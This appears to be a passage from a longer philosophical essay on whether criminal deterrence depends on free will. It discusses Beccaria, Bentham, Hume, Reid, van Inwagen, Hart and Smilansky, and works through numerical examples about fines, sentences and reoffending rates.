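According to *The Classical and Positivist Schools of Criminology*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, the classical school of Beccaria and Bentham held that offenders freely choose to break the law and that proportionate punishment can deter them. The positivist school explained crime by biological, psychological and social forces, and put more emphasis on rehabilitation. Deterrence therefore seems to be associated with free will rather than determinism.

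But the same summary describes modern deterrence theory under "neoclassical" criminology, which it associates with soft determinism, a halfway position between the two schools. (Philosophers use the phrase differently. Their soft determinist believes that determinism is completely true and that people have free will anyway.)

Open Oregon's *Classical School of Criminology* explains that Enlightenment philosophers described people as rational agents with free will in opposition to the church, which often blamed crime on demonic possession. In this sense, a thief acts freely if he thought about the theft and decided on it himself, without a demon making him do it. Carl is free in this sense when he weighs the fine against the drill, even if the past determined what he would decide.

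### Beccaria and gravity

Mueller (1990), in *Whose Prophet Is Cesare Beccaria?*, reports that students of criminology have found a theory of free will behind Beccaria's principles. But Beccaria often described human behavior in terms of physical forces. In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, he wrote that the force driving people towards their private interest is like gravity and acts constantly unless an obstacle opposes it. He called punishments "political obstacles" and compared the legislator to an architect who has to counteract the weight of the building. He also thought that only pleasure and pain move feeling beings to act.

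Beccaria goes further in his chapter on torture, where he says that every act of the will is proportional to the force of the impression on the senses. Strong enough pain fills the mind and compels the sufferer to take the quickest way to end it, so an innocent man will confess. His answer is "an effect as necessary" as the effects of fire or boiling water in trials by ordeal.

Beirne (1991), in *Inventing criminology*, rejects the textbook picture of Beccaria. He argues that Beccaria was influenced by the "science of man" that Scottish thinkers were developing, and believed that material and social causes determine what criminals do. Beirne thinks Beccaria wrote obscurely partly to protect himself.

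The torture chapter only partly supports Beirne. Beccaria objects that a tortured man's answer is as necessary as a scald. If all testimony were equally necessary, this would be no special objection to torture, so perhaps he thought the will had more liberty in calmer conditions. But a determinist could make the same objection, because a witness's memory can cause his answer in an ordinary courtroom, whereas on the rack the cause is pain, which affects the innocent too. So these chapters fit determinism well but don't prove that Beccaria believed it. Either way, nothing in his account of how punishment prevents crime relies on uncaused choices.

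### Schafer and Glaser

The criminologist Stephen Schafer (1977) argued for the textbook assumption in *The Problem of Free Will in Criminology*. He complained that his colleagues collected figures on crime without asking whether criminals had free will. If the determinists were right, he wrote, the impulses behind all our actions would be irresistible, and punishing or reforming anybody would be an "illogical and meaningless effort". He thought the opposite extreme was just as bad. If nothing outside people influenced their will, all criminals ought to receive equal penalties, and research into the causes of crime would be pointless.

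Schafer mistakenly defined determinism as the view that the will, if there is such a thing, doesn't motivate action. Many participants in the French-fries study made the same mistake. An impulse is irresistible if the person would act on it whatever the penalty, and determinism doesn't imply that anyone has such impulses. Carl, for example, resisted the temptation of the drill once he noticed the guard.

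Schafer took a compromise position, that people have free will but upbringing and social pressure limit it before they are old enough to use it. The weaker this process is, the freer people are to choose crime. But this is a claim about what causes crime. If parents and teachers can change what a person is willing to do, it is hard to see why the threat of a fine couldn't do so too. It is also hard to see why threats would stop working if such influences were strong enough to determine every choice.

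The journal invited the sociologist Daniel Glaser to reply in the same issue. In *The Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism in Criminology*, Glaser (1977) argued that there was no problem to solve. A gardener may say that a plant grew because it had good soil, water and sunshine, while a plant physiologist describes its nutrition chemically and a biophysicist describes how it gets energy from light. All of them can be right. Glaser argued that we similarly use the language of free will to hold people responsible and the language of determinism to explain or influence what they do. Researchers can test whether a deterrence policy works, but he thought that whether people "really are" responsible is only a question of which language we prefer.

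Glaser was right that deterrence can be tested, as the studies of police patrols and tax letters show. The comparison with plants is less convincing, because the gardener and the biophysicist don't disagree, whereas compatibilists and incompatibilists apparently do. Peter van Inwagen insists that both sides mean the same thing by "able to do otherwise", so one of them must be wrong.

Glaser also thought human conduct isn't always fully determined, because people meet new situations and respond creatively. But new behaviour can be determined too. A chess program may reach a position nobody has seen before, and its code still determines its move.

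Finally, Glaser found it paradoxical that shaping conduct by rewards and punishments seems to imply both that people choose freely and that whoever controls the rewards determines what they do. This is a paradox only if choices can't have causes. When the shop hires a guard, Carl chooses not to take the drill, and the shop has influenced his choice.

### From steady crime figures to doubts about punishment

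In the nineteenth century, determinism became linked with doubts about punishment because the number of crimes hardly seemed to change. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, studied the records of the French criminal courts from 1826 to 1831. In his best-known passage on them, reproduced in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*, he reported that the same crimes happened every year with the same frequency and brought the same punishments in the same proportions. He claimed that he could predict how many people would become murderers, forgers and poisoners almost as one can predict births and deaths. He wrote that society prepares the ground for crime and that the criminal is its instrument.

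Quetelet concluded that the crime figures stayed the same because their causes did, so changing people's institutions, habits and education would change the figures too. On his view, the steady figures don't mean that a country will have the same number of murders whatever its laws are.

His figures don't show that anything determined each individual crime, either. In the introduction to his translation of Quetelet's *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1984), Sawyer Sylvester explains that Quetelet distinguished constant causes from accidental ones, whose influence fades as the number of observations grows. Sylvester thinks that age, sex and education would count as constant causes and free will probably as an accidental one. On this view, the yearly totals would be steady however much free will people had.

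Quetelet's figures can't show that punishment is useless, because the punishments were as steady as the crimes. If Town A's council had never hired more police, the town would have had 80 thefts every year, and a statistician could have called that figure a law of nature. But thefts halved when the residents saw the new police on the streets.

The Italian lawyer Enrico Ferri, a leader of the positivist school, did use regularities like these to cast doubt on punishment. He denied free will, and in the 1880s he proposed a "law of criminal saturation". Just as a given amount of water at a given temperature dissolves only a fixed amount of a substance, he claimed, a society in given conditions produces a fixed amount of crime. He thought that penalties had little effect on this amount, and recommended "penal substitutes", reforms that would remove the causes of crime. For example, smuggling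 had survived for centuries despite penalties that included cutting off hands, but it declined when governments lowered import duties.

People can easily confuse Ferri's claim with fatalism:

- The fatalist claim is that there will be the same amount of crime whatever anyone does.
- Ferri's claim is that penalties affect the amount of crime much less than other causes do.

Ferri's comparison with chemistry counts against fatalism. At 20°C, 100 grams of water dissolve about 200 grams of sugar, but at 60°C they dissolve nearly 300 grams. The limit is fixed at each temperature, but heating the water raises it. Fatalism would also imply that lowering import duties is as useless against smuggling as cutting off smugglers' hands.

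Ferri's claim is empirical, and the evidence is mixed. The claim fits the Florida teenagers, who barely responded to the threat of adult courts, but not Buenos Aires, where car thefts fell sharply on the guarded blocks.

Even the example of smuggling doesn't show that penalties did nothing. Suppose a smuggler expects to gain £100 from a cargo while duties are high, and his expected penalty is £40, so he smuggles it. If lower duties cut his gain to £30, he stops, but with no penalty he would go on smuggling for the £30. The lower duties may therefore have worked by bringing the gain below the expected penalty.

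### Regular motives

Hume thought the dispute over liberty and necessity was about words. He argued that when we say one event in nature makes another necessary, we know only that events of the two kinds regularly go together and that we infer one from the other. He thought the same was true of motives and actions. A prisoner who wants to escape would rather try to break through the stone and iron of his cell than persuade his gaoler, because he expects the gaoler to be at least as unyielding. A man who leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross shouldn't expect to find it there an hour later.

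Hume wrote that laws are based on rewards and punishments, so lawmakers suppose that these motives have "a regular and uniform influence on the mind", producing good actions and preventing bad ones. He counted this influence as an example of necessity.

He also believed that the regularity had no exceptions. When people behave unexpectedly, he thought, there is a hidden cause, just as a grain of dust can stop a clock. If an obliging man gives a rude answer, perhaps he has a toothache or hasn't had his dinner.

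But lawmakers don't need complete regularity, as Hume's own example of the purse shows. Suppose that 500 people walk past it in an hour, and that each has a 2% chance of taking it, with nothing in the past settling whether they will. The chance that the purse is still there at the end is

0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 24,000.

Someone who leaves gold where many people pass can be practically certain of losing it, even if no single passer-by's choice is determined. Similarly, a parliament setting a fine wants to know roughly how many people will steal, but it does not need to know which ones.

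Hume thought people also had liberty, by which he meant "a power of acting or not acting" as the will decides. Anyone who isn't a prisoner in chains has it. Deterrence needs this kind of liberty. If someone throws a man through a shop window, no penalty for breaking windows could have stopped the man from breaking the glass. If textbook writers mean only this by free will, they are right that deterrence assumes it, but people can have it in a determined world.

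### Reid's reply

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid rejected Hume's conclusion in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). Reid believed that people have the power to make choices that nothing settles in advance, and he denied that this made laws useless. He argued that motives influence people as advice does, and a man who receives advice is still free to ignore it. He compared conflicting motives to lawyers arguing opposite sides of a case. The judge listens to both and then decides, and one lawyer's win doesn't show that he was the more powerful speaker. On this view, free agents can live under a system of rewards and punishments because reasonable people pay attention to reasons.

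Reid's reply shows that libertarians about free will can believe in deterrence, but it leaves open what "influence" amounts to. Suppose a thousand people each have a judge of this kind in their heads, and the government doubles the fine for theft, which gives the lawyer for honesty a better case. The higher fine reduces theft only if the judges then decide for honesty more often, and in that case Hume has a regular connection between the fine and people's behaviour. Reid and Hume would still disagree about whether anything settled each verdict, but theft would fall by the same amount whichever of them was right.

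Some modern libertarians accept that reasons are causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Kane holds that our reasons cause our choices without determining them. Someone with this view can explain deterrence as a determinist does, except that the fear of a fine makes honesty more likely rather than certain.

### Deterrence in a world of chance

Let a be the probability that a person steals if there is no fine, and b the probability that the same person steals if there is one, with everything else about the situation the same. The fine deters to the extent that a is larger than b:

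deterrent effect = a − b.

If determinism is true, a and b can each be only 0% or 100% for a particular person in a particular situation. If chance plays a part, they can be anything in between. The table gives an example of success and failure in each kind of world.

| World | Without the fine (a) | With the fine (b) | Deterrent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined, and the fine is enough to stop the theft | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
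| Determined, and the fine is too small | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Chancy, and the person takes some notice of the fine | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| Chancy, and the person ignores the fine | 12% | 12% | 0 |

If a thousand people are like the one in the third row, we should expect about 120 thefts without the fine and about 80 with it. Luck will usually move each figure by no more than about 20, so the fine's effect will normally be visible. With only a hundred such people, we should expect 12 thefts without the fine and 8 with it, and about one time in seven, luck would produce more thefts with the fine than without it.

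Chance does make one difference, which is that there may be no fact about whom the fine deterred. In a determined world there is such a fact, even if nobody could discover it, because the people deterred are those who would have stolen without the fine and don't steal with it. If chance plays a part and a woman doesn't steal, perhaps all we can truthfully say is that she had an 8% chance of stealing with the fine and would have had a 12% chance without it. We would still expect 40 fewer thefts among the thousand people, so a government could judge the fine exactly as before.

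Philosophers used to treat determinism as equivalent to the claim that every event has a cause, which would imply that threats can be causes only if determinism is true. They now generally accept that a cause can make an event more likely without guaranteeing it. Doctors say that smoking causes lung cancer, and they would still say so if they learned that chance plays a part in which smokers get it.

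### The consequence argument

Many philosophers think that if determinism is true, nobody can do anything except what they actually do. If Carl steals the drill and could not have done otherwise, it may seem that no threat could have stopped him. The best-known argument for this view of our abilities is van Inwagen's consequence argument. In outline, the argument is that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born isn't up to us, and neither are the laws, so their consequences aren't up to us either.

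Van Inwagen also stated it formally. Let S stand for "Carl steals the drill", P₀ for the state of the world at some time before there were any people, and L for the laws of nature. Let Np mean "p is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". He relied on two rules:

- Alpha: if p is necessarily true, then Np.
- Beta: if Np and N(p → q), then Nq.

Beta seems sensible. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun will explode, and nobody has a choice about whether its exploding would end all life on Earth, then nobody has a choice about whether life on Earth will end. The argument then runs:

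1. □((P₀ & L) → S), because determinism is true.
2. So □(P₀ → (L → S)), which is the same thing rearranged.
3. So N(P₀ → (L → S)), by Alpha.
4. NP₀, because nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. So N(L → S), by Beta.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. So NS, by Beta.

This argument doesn't rest on the fatalist's mistake of moving from "it is certain, given the past, that Carl will steal" to "he will steal whatever he decides", but it does have a technical flaw, which Thomas McKay and David Johnson pointed out in 1996. Suppose that nobody tosses a fair coin. It doesn't land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, since nobody could have made it land heads. The same goes for tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that nobody had a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, but anyone could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted this and repaired the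 argument by changing Np to mean that p is true and nobody could ever do anything such that, if they did it, p might be false. Someone could have tossed the coin, and it might then have landed heads, so the example no longer works.

David Lewis gave a different reply. He argued that if Carl could have left the drill, then the past or the laws would have been slightly different if he had left. This doesn't imply that Carl could have *caused* the past or the laws to be different, which would be incredible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a successful answer to one version of the argument, but calls it natural to think that we can do only what the actual past and laws allow. It also reports a growing consensus that incompatibilists are right about the ability to do otherwise.

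Suppose they are right. S can be any true statement, so let D stand for "Carl leaves the drill because he remembers the guard". If determinism is true and Carl does this, the same seven steps lead to ND. But ND means that D is true and that nobody had a choice about it. So the guard did deter Carl, and the argument can't show that threats never deter anybody.

The same reasoning applies to the shopkeeper who hired the guard and the politicians who set the fine. If the argument is sound, none of them could have done otherwise. That may matter a great deal to whether anyone deserves praise or blame, but the guard can still prevent thefts, just as a dam prevents floods without choosing to.

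### Changing the circumstances

The consequence argument is about whether Carl could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. Deterrence doesn't require that ability, because a threat works by changing the circumstances, as the shop does when it hires a guard.

We can imagine restarting the world a hundred times from the moment Carl sees the drill. If determinism is true, he leaves the drill every time if he thinks the risk is 30%, and steals it every time if he thinks the risk is 10%. If determinism is false and Carl can go either way in identical circumstances, he might steal the drill 10 times when he thinks the risk is 30%, and 90 times when he thinks it is 10%.

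The guard prevents most of the thefts in both cases. He is a little less effective here when customers have the power to do otherwise in identical circumstances, since he then cuts the number of thefts by 80 in a hundred instead of by all of them. Carl might need this power to deserve the fine, but the shopkeeper is paying the guard to prevent thefts, so he has no reason to want his customers to have it.

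## Whom can no threat deter?

A threat can deter some acts but not others, even if determinism is true. Suppose a library fines people £20 for whispering or sneezing. Under determinism, the past settled every whisper and every sneeze. The fine still reduces whispering, because readers who are about to whisper remember it and keep quiet. It hardly affects sneezing, and raising it to £200 wouldn't help.

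The conclusion of the idle argument is therefore true of most sneezes, which happen whatever the penalty. Russell uses "local fatalism" for circumstances in which deliberation is futile, and "universal fatalism" for the view that it is always futile. For punishment, an act is a case of local fatalism if the person would have done it however large the penalty. Whether that is so depends on how the act is caused. Whispers and sneezes all have causes, but a whisper depends on what the reader thinks of the fine, while a sneeze depends on the dust in his nose. Fines would still fail to prevent some harms if determinism were false. If a chance event in a nerve made a man's arm jerk and break a vase, no fine could have prevented it, even though nothing had settled the breakage in advance.

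Local fatalism applies to particular acts, so a threat that is useless at one moment may be effective against the same person a few hours earlier. A driver may be too drunk at midnight to think about his licence, but he was sober at seven, when he drove to the pub instead of taking the bus. This may be one reason why penalties in Washington State reduced repeat drink-driving, even though drivers commit that offence with impaired judgement.

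### Bentham's six cases

Jeremy Bentham thought all punishment was an evil, justified only if it prevented a greater one. He therefore opposed punishing people where it can't prevent anything. In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he listed six kinds of case in which punishment "must be inefficacious". The examples in the table are modern.

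| Bentham's case | Example | Where the threat fails |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty comes after the act | Parliament bans fireworks in June and fines people who lit them in May | In May there was no threat |
| The law never reached the person | A visitor breaks a by-law that the council didn't publish | He has no belief about the penalty |
| The prospect of punishment can't influence the person | A small child, or somebody insane or very drunk | He can't weigh the penalty |
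| The person doesn't know that the law covers this act | A man takes a stranger's umbrella, thinking it is his own | He doesn't connect the penalty with what he is doing |
| Obeying would bring something at least as bad | A woman breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard | She weighs the penalty, and the blizzard is worse |
| The body doesn't follow the will | Somebody shoves a man's hand through a window | His decision has no effect |

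The threat of punishment can affect Carl's decision at the shelf, but it fails in each of these cases for a different reason. The man with the umbrella would have put it back if anyone had told him whose it was, so the law against theft does generally work on him. The man whose hand goes through the window may be terrified of the penalty, but his fear cannot stop his hand.

Bentham knew that people usually excuse children and the insane for another reason, that they lack "the free use of their will". He thought this was relevant only so far as it implied that the threat couldn't work on them. He could therefore explain why a threat fails on a madman and works on a shopkeeper without deciding whether either has free will.

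The list leaves out the person who knows the law, understands it and is confident of getting away with it. Bentham dealt with him in the next chapter, *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*, arguing that a penalty has to grow as it becomes less certain and more distant. If Carl thinks he has a 10% chance of paying a fine, only a fine above £500 will outweigh a £50 drill. If he thinks the chance is 1%, the fine has to exceed £5,000. But if he is sure that nobody will catch him, his expected penalty is zero whatever the fine, and his theft is a case of local fatalism until something changes his mind about the risk.

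### Passion, madness and distance

Some of Bentham's contemporaries thought his careful rules were wasted effort because "passion does not calculate". He replied that everybody calculates when pain and pleasure are at stake, though some do it less exactly than others. He would not exclude even madmen, and remarked in a note that nearly all of them fear the strait waistcoat.

This is consistent with his own list of cases where threats are useless. The list includes insanity, but he writes only that an insane person may not respond to evils as *distant* as those the law threatens. A straitjacket hanging on the wall is a much nearer threat than a trial next spring. A man in a rage may have no thought of prison and still hold back if he sees a policeman across the street. Many people who are too psychotic, angry or drunk to be deterred by a prison sentence may still be deterred by something nearer,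 though probably not a man who believes that the policeman is a hallucination.

Compulsion is harder to place, because Bentham's list has no separate entry for it. Hart, whose objection to Bentham comes below, thought most people had come to accept that a man can control his muscles, know exactly what he is doing and still be unable to resist an urge. If the urge stops him from weighing the penalty at all, he belongs with the insane. If he weighs it, decides against the act and does it anyway, he is closer to the man whose hand somebody shoves, except that the force comes from within him. Either way, he belongs on the list only if a bigger or nearer threat would not stop him. A compulsive shoplifter who never steals while a guard is watching does not belong there, because he is responding to a threat.

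### Nothing left to lose

A threat also fails to deter people who weigh it correctly if it adds nothing to the penalty they already face. Bentham's example is a man who beats his neighbour. If the law punishes ten blows no more harshly than five, he risks nothing more by striking the last five. Similarly, if the fine is £200 however much Carl steals from the hardware shop, a second drill gains him £50 and adds nothing to his penalty. Once he has decided to steal one drill, the fine gives him no reason to leave the second.

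Very harsh laws can have the same effect. If a country hangs people for robbery, a robber who kills the only witness risks no extra punishment and becomes harder to catch. A commenter made this point under *Crime and punishment*, a 2011 post by Phil Goetz on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. Another observed that much of the punishment for a crime is the stigma, both among acquaintances and in background checks. A man who already has a criminal record has less reputation to lose, so he suffers less from the same sentence than a neighbour without one would.

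A smaller penalty for the lesser crime often fixes this kind of failure. If the law fines Carl £20 for every £10 of goods he takes, the second drill adds as much to his fine as the first.

### How offenders differ

Most people who break the law are neither insane nor desperate, and they respond to punishment to different degrees. Durlauf and Nagin compare punishments to medicines, which work on some patients, do nothing for others and make a few worse. The average effect of a punishment can therefore match hardly anyone's response. Even among the Italian prisoners released early under threat of a longer sentence if they reoffended, the threat presumably had no effect on some.

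Researchers disagree about whether threats work better on people who are prone to crime. Some studies found only a weak effect on the people least prone to it, and others found a strong one. A weak effect is easy to explain, since most of these people wouldn't steal even if it were legal. Many of the studies asked university students whether they would commit a minor offence, and few students are much inclined to serious crime.

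Offenders can have good reason to perceive different risks of punishment. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, a review of research on drug offenders, gives the example of a city that punishes 5% of its drug offenders each year. One offender there is a company employee who sells small amounts of cannabis to help with household bills. He belongs to no gang and doesn't touch cocaine, so he has reason to think his own risk is below 5%. He may be right, because the average includes people who take much bigger risks.

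His case also shows that deterrence is a matter of degree. Criminologists use the term "restrictive deterrence" when fear of punishment makes people offend less often, or on a smaller scale, without making them stop. If the employee sells only small amounts because he is afraid of a long sentence, the threat has worked on him, although the police would count him as someone it failed to deter.

People also learn about risk in different ways. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagined a city that hires a robot policeman programmed to shoot violent criminals. A criminal mastermind reads the published program and cancels his plans before the robot fires a shot, whereas an ordinary thug changes his behaviour only after seeing what happens to other thugs. If a hidden fault in the program stopped the gun from loading, the robot would still deter the mastermind until he noticed that everyone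 else was unharmed, but it would never deter the thug.

Offenders differ in impatience too. It may be one reason why certainty deters more than severity, a rule that Nagin, in *Deterrence*, restricts to the certainty of being caught. Some arithmetic shows how much difference impatience can make. Suppose that one man cares 5% less about each year in prison than about the year before it, and another man cares 50% less. If the first year counts as 1 for both of them, these are the weights of whole sentences:

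| Sentence | Man who cares 5% less each year | Man who cares 50% less each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| However long | less than 20 | less than 2 |

Doubling the sentence from five years to ten makes it 77% worse for the patient man and 3% worse for the impatient one. The bottom row is the sum of the infinite series 1 + d + d² + …, which equals 1/(1 − d), where d is 0.95 for the patient man and 0.5 for the impatient one.

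Suppose the impatient man is thinking of burgling a house in London, where the police solved 6% of burglaries in 2017–18, and that everyone they catch goes to prison. Even an endless sentence has an expected weight of only 6% of 2, or 0.12, which is as bad for him as about six weeks in prison for certain. If the burglary is worth more to him than that, no prison sentence of any length will stop him. But a higher chance of being caught might. If the police solved 12% of burglaries, the maximum would rise to the equivalent of about twelve weeks.

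### Hart's objection

Bentham's list is often used to explain why the law excuses people. On this view, a court shouldn't punish the insane, or people who act by accident or under duress, because the threat of punishment could never have stopped them and punishing them would cause suffering to no purpose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, calls this the "economy of threats" and argues that it rests on a non sequitur.

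Bentham has shown that threatening an insane man is useless, but punishing him may still help to keep the threat effective for everybody else. Hart points out that people often plead loss of consciousness, or some other abnormal mental state or excuse, without any real basis, and sometimes succeed because such pleas are hard to disprove. If the law accepted no excuses, some people who now break it in the hope that such a plea will succeed would obey it.

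Suppose Carl puts the chance of being stopped at the door at 30%, so his expected penalty is £60 and he doesn't steal the £50 drill. Then he learns that the court lets people off if they forgot to pay, and he thinks it would believe him one time in three. His expected penalty drops to £40, and he steals the drill. Abolishing the excuse would raise his expected penalty back to £60 and prevent the theft, but the town would then also fine customers who really did forget.

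*Underlying Theories of "Excuse"*, a chapter of a criminal law textbook, endorses Hart's objection and adds that, on a purely deterrent view, abolishing all excuses might therefore be socially useful. Teaching notes from Pomona College on a later Hart essay mention another possible benefit, that people would take more care if they knew "it was an accident" wouldn't save them.

Bentham saw part of the problem. In a note to his list, he concedes that children and drunks can't in practice have complete immunity, because it is hard to establish whether someone was in the relevant state at the time. But he insists that if courts could establish this without mistakes, punishing such people would clearly be wrong. His reply covers liars like Carl, but even with perfect courts, punishing such people would still give people an incentive to take care.

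A second defence comes from the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whom Hart quotes. Williams thought that scientific tests could identify the mentally deranged as a distinct class, so excusing them would be safe because nobody else could get into the class by pretending. This is a sensible answer as far as the tests can be trusted, but people could still fake excuses that depend on their own account of what they knew or intended.

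Like Schafer, though, Williams thought that determinism makes impulses irresistible, writing that "every impulse if not in fact resisted was in those circumstances irresistible". But the circumstances include the penalty. In Town A, 40 residents still stole after the council hired more police. If they had put the chance of capture at 50% instead of 30%, the expected penalty would have been £100 and none of them would have stolen.

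*Justifications and Excuses* (1980), a law review article, gives a different reason to think that excuses don't weaken the law. I can't tell myself that it is all right to kill somebody because I am insane and don't know what I am doing, since anyone able to reason like this does know. A genuine excuse is therefore no licence to offend. This is right, but Hart was worried about people who plan to *pretend* to have an excuse, which they can do without contradiction.

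Goetz suggested in the LessWrong post that neuroscience leaves less and less room for responsibility, and that the law should give up blame and concentrate on deterring crime. One commenter replied that any system of deterrence has to decide whom to punish, and that culpability is simply the name of the category it uses. Goetz also accepted an argument, credited to a user called Constant, that punishing people who can't be deterred does nothing to deter the rest, so a law aimed purely at deterrence should punish them more lightly and needs a notion of culpability to identify them.

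The general claim is hard to deny, since a fine deters theft only if it falls on thieves more than on other people. Constant's further step has the gap that Hart found in Bentham's argument, because punishing people who cannot be deterred may well help to deter the rest. Deterrence needs *some* way of sorting people, but the best way may ignore their state of mind. Sorting people to keep crime down is also different from sorting them by what they deserve, though the two might pick out many of the same people.

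Whether excuses help or hurt deterrence seems to depend on the numbers. Abolishing the excuse of forgetting puts honest but absent-minded customers at risk of punishment, which weakens the threat just as a careless guard does. If Carl runs a 6% risk of the fine even if he steals nothing, stealing the drill adds only £48 to his expected penalty, so he takes it after all. Hart allows that a system with excuses may be the most efficient way of maintaining the law, and denies only that this is obvious or necessary.

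Hart himself defends excuses because they protect individuals against the rest of society, not because of their effect on crime. He accepts that this protection probably makes the law's threats somewhat less effective. If the law punished accidents, nobody could plan a life that kept them out of prison, since they might be jailed for stumbling in a crowd. Excuses let people's choices determine more of what happens to them. Hart argues that this benefit would be real even if determinism were true, because people's choices would still have consequences.

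### What reoffending rates measure

People who think threats don't work often point to how many prisoners reoffend. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter cited studies that put the American reoffending rate at over 60% and concluded that deterrence "doesn't seem to be working too well". Another replied that the rate can be high even when deterrence is very effective, because the people who go to prison are the ones it deters least.

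Imagine 1,000 people who would all steal if there were no penalty. With a penalty, 900 of them are easy to deter and each have a 2% chance of stealing in a given year, while the other 100 are hard to deter and each have an 80% chance. In the first year, 18 of the easy group and 80 of the hard group steal, which makes 98 thieves instead of 1,000. Suppose the police catch all 98, a court punishes them briefly, and the experience changes nobody. The next year about 64 of them steal again, nearly all from the hard group. The reoffending rate is 66%, even though the threat prevents 90% of thefts.

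Now suppose the government improves the threat until nobody in the easy group steals. The number of thieves falls from 98 to 80, but the reoffending rate rises to 80%, because all the remaining thieves are hard to deter. A reformer who judged the law by its reoffending rate would think it had got worse.

The same selection affects anyone who works with offenders. A prison officer may meet hundreds of people whom the threat of prison didn't stop and conclude that it stops nobody, because he never meets Ann, who thought about prison outside the jeweller's and walked on.

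A reoffending rate isn't a good measure of specific deterrence either. To find out whether prison deterred the people sent there, researchers have to compare them with similar people who got a different punishment, as Petrich and colleagues did. A low rate can also mislead. One LessWrong commenter imagined a man who murders his wife and would clearly never murder anyone else. He won't kill again whether he serves twenty years or goes free, so his not reoffending is no evidence that the sentence deterred him. Freeing him, though, might make other husbands less afraid to kill their wives.

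## Could a society that denied desert still deter crime?

The guard in the hardware shop prevents thefts whether or not thieves deserve their fines. Many people who doubt free will conclude from cases like this that determinism removes desert but not deterrence. In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, the psychologists Greene and Cohen (2004) argue that free will as people ordinarily understand it is an illusion. They think courts should punish only for the good it does, mainly by deterring crime and containing dangerous people, and not to give criminals what they deserve. Compatibilists, libertarians and hard determinists (who believe that determinism is true and rules out free will) can all accept this approach, because the effects of a punishment don't depend on whether anybody is guilty in some ultimate sense.

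The biologist Jerry Coyne has made the same case to a wider public. In a USA Today article quoted by the blog Thinking to Believe (2012), he called punishments "environmental factors that can influence the brains" of criminals and other people. Someone who sees a thief go to jail may become less likely to steal, as Carl did when he saw the guard stop somebody at the door. In an earlier post on Why Evolution Is True, *Why your concept of "free will" is important* (2011), Coyne named deterrence and the protection of society as the two aims of punishment that determinism leaves "somewhat unscathed".

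Greene, Cohen and Coyne are right that threats of punishment would still deter people. It is less clear that a society that denied desert could justify making those threats. If the consequence argument convinced a whole country that nobody deserves blame, its citizens might decide that they owe compensation to everyone they punish, and the compensation might cancel the threat. Deterrence would then fail because of the citizens' moral beliefs, even though thieves would still fear an uncompensated fine.

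### Paying people to go to prison

The Israeli philosopher Saul Smilansky gave the best-known version of this argument in *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011). It runs roughly as follows:

1. If hard determinism is true, nobody deserves punishment.
2. There would still be criminals, and society would still have to keep some of them away from everyone else.
3. Confining people who don't deserve it, for the benefit of others, does them an injustice, so society has to compensate them.
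4. Losing one's liberty is so bad that the compensation would have to be enormous.
5. With enormous compensation, confinement would no longer frighten people, and some would commit crimes to get it.
6. Crime would therefore rise, and society would have to confine and compensate more and more people.

Smilansky calls this kind of confinement "funishment". Kimberly Ferzan, a legal scholar who reviewed his paper for the online journal Jotwell, reports that the buildings would have to be as secure as prisons but would otherwise "resemble five-star hotels". Law-abiding people would pay for them while becoming less safe. Smilansky concludes that hard determinism is self-defeating in practice, which does not mean that it is false.

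Smilansky isn't a hard determinist himself, and in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism* (2025) he complains that many writers take him for one. He holds that people have a kind of control that matters for responsibility even without libertarian free will, but he agrees with hard determinists that something important is missing.

Some arithmetic shows how compensation weakens a threat. Suppose that a man is thinking of committing a robbery that would bring him £1,000, and that he would keep the money even if the police caught him. He puts the chance of that at 10%. It would mean a year in prison, which is as bad for him as losing £30,000. His expected penalty is

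10% × (£30,000 − compensation).

| Compensation for the year | What prison costs him overall | Expected penalty | Does he rob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £30,000 | £3,000 | No |
| £15,000 | £15,000 | £1,500 | No |
| £25,000 | £5,000 | £500 | Yes |
| £30,000 | Nothing | £0 | Yes |
| £35,000 | He gains £5,000 | −£500 | Yes, and he hopes the police catch him |

The threat of prison stops deterring this man when compensation reaches £20,000, well before it covers his whole loss. Full compensation would leave him no better or worse off in prison, but it would attract people who mind prison less. If every prisoner got £30,000 a year, a homeless man for whom a year inside is only as bad as losing £10,000 would come out £20,000 ahead.

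### Do innocent people have a claim to full compensation?

Most hard determinists accept steps 1 and 2, and the table supports step 5. The argument depends on steps 3 and 4, which together imply that society must fully or almost fully compensate anyone it harms who doesn't deserve it.

The premise that undeserved punishment must be fully compensated applies to fines too. If Carl doesn't deserve to lose £200, the court would have to return the £200 it fined him. No penalty could then leave an offender worse off, so no threat could deter anybody.

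Smilansky defends the premise in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble* (2024). He argues that morality starts from the rule that we should treat everyone as innocent until they become guilty through their own free actions, and that desert justifies departing from this rule. If nobody can become guilty, he writes, "the moral baseline of innocence remains", and ignoring it would be unjust. This is his answer to people who think that if desert makes no sense, injustice makes no sense either, and governments can punish people whenever it is useful.

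That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that without desert, society could treat people however it liked. But innocent people don't usually have a claim to full compensation for the burdens society puts on them. Governments tax innocent people to pay for other people's hospitals, and few people think they should give the money back. If generous treatment of prisoners led to a thousand more robberies, the victims would be innocent too and wouldn't deserve their losses, and the rule gives no reason to put the prisoners' claims ahead of theirs. A society that took both groups' claims seriously might compensate the robber in the table, but it would have a reason to pay him less than £20,000.

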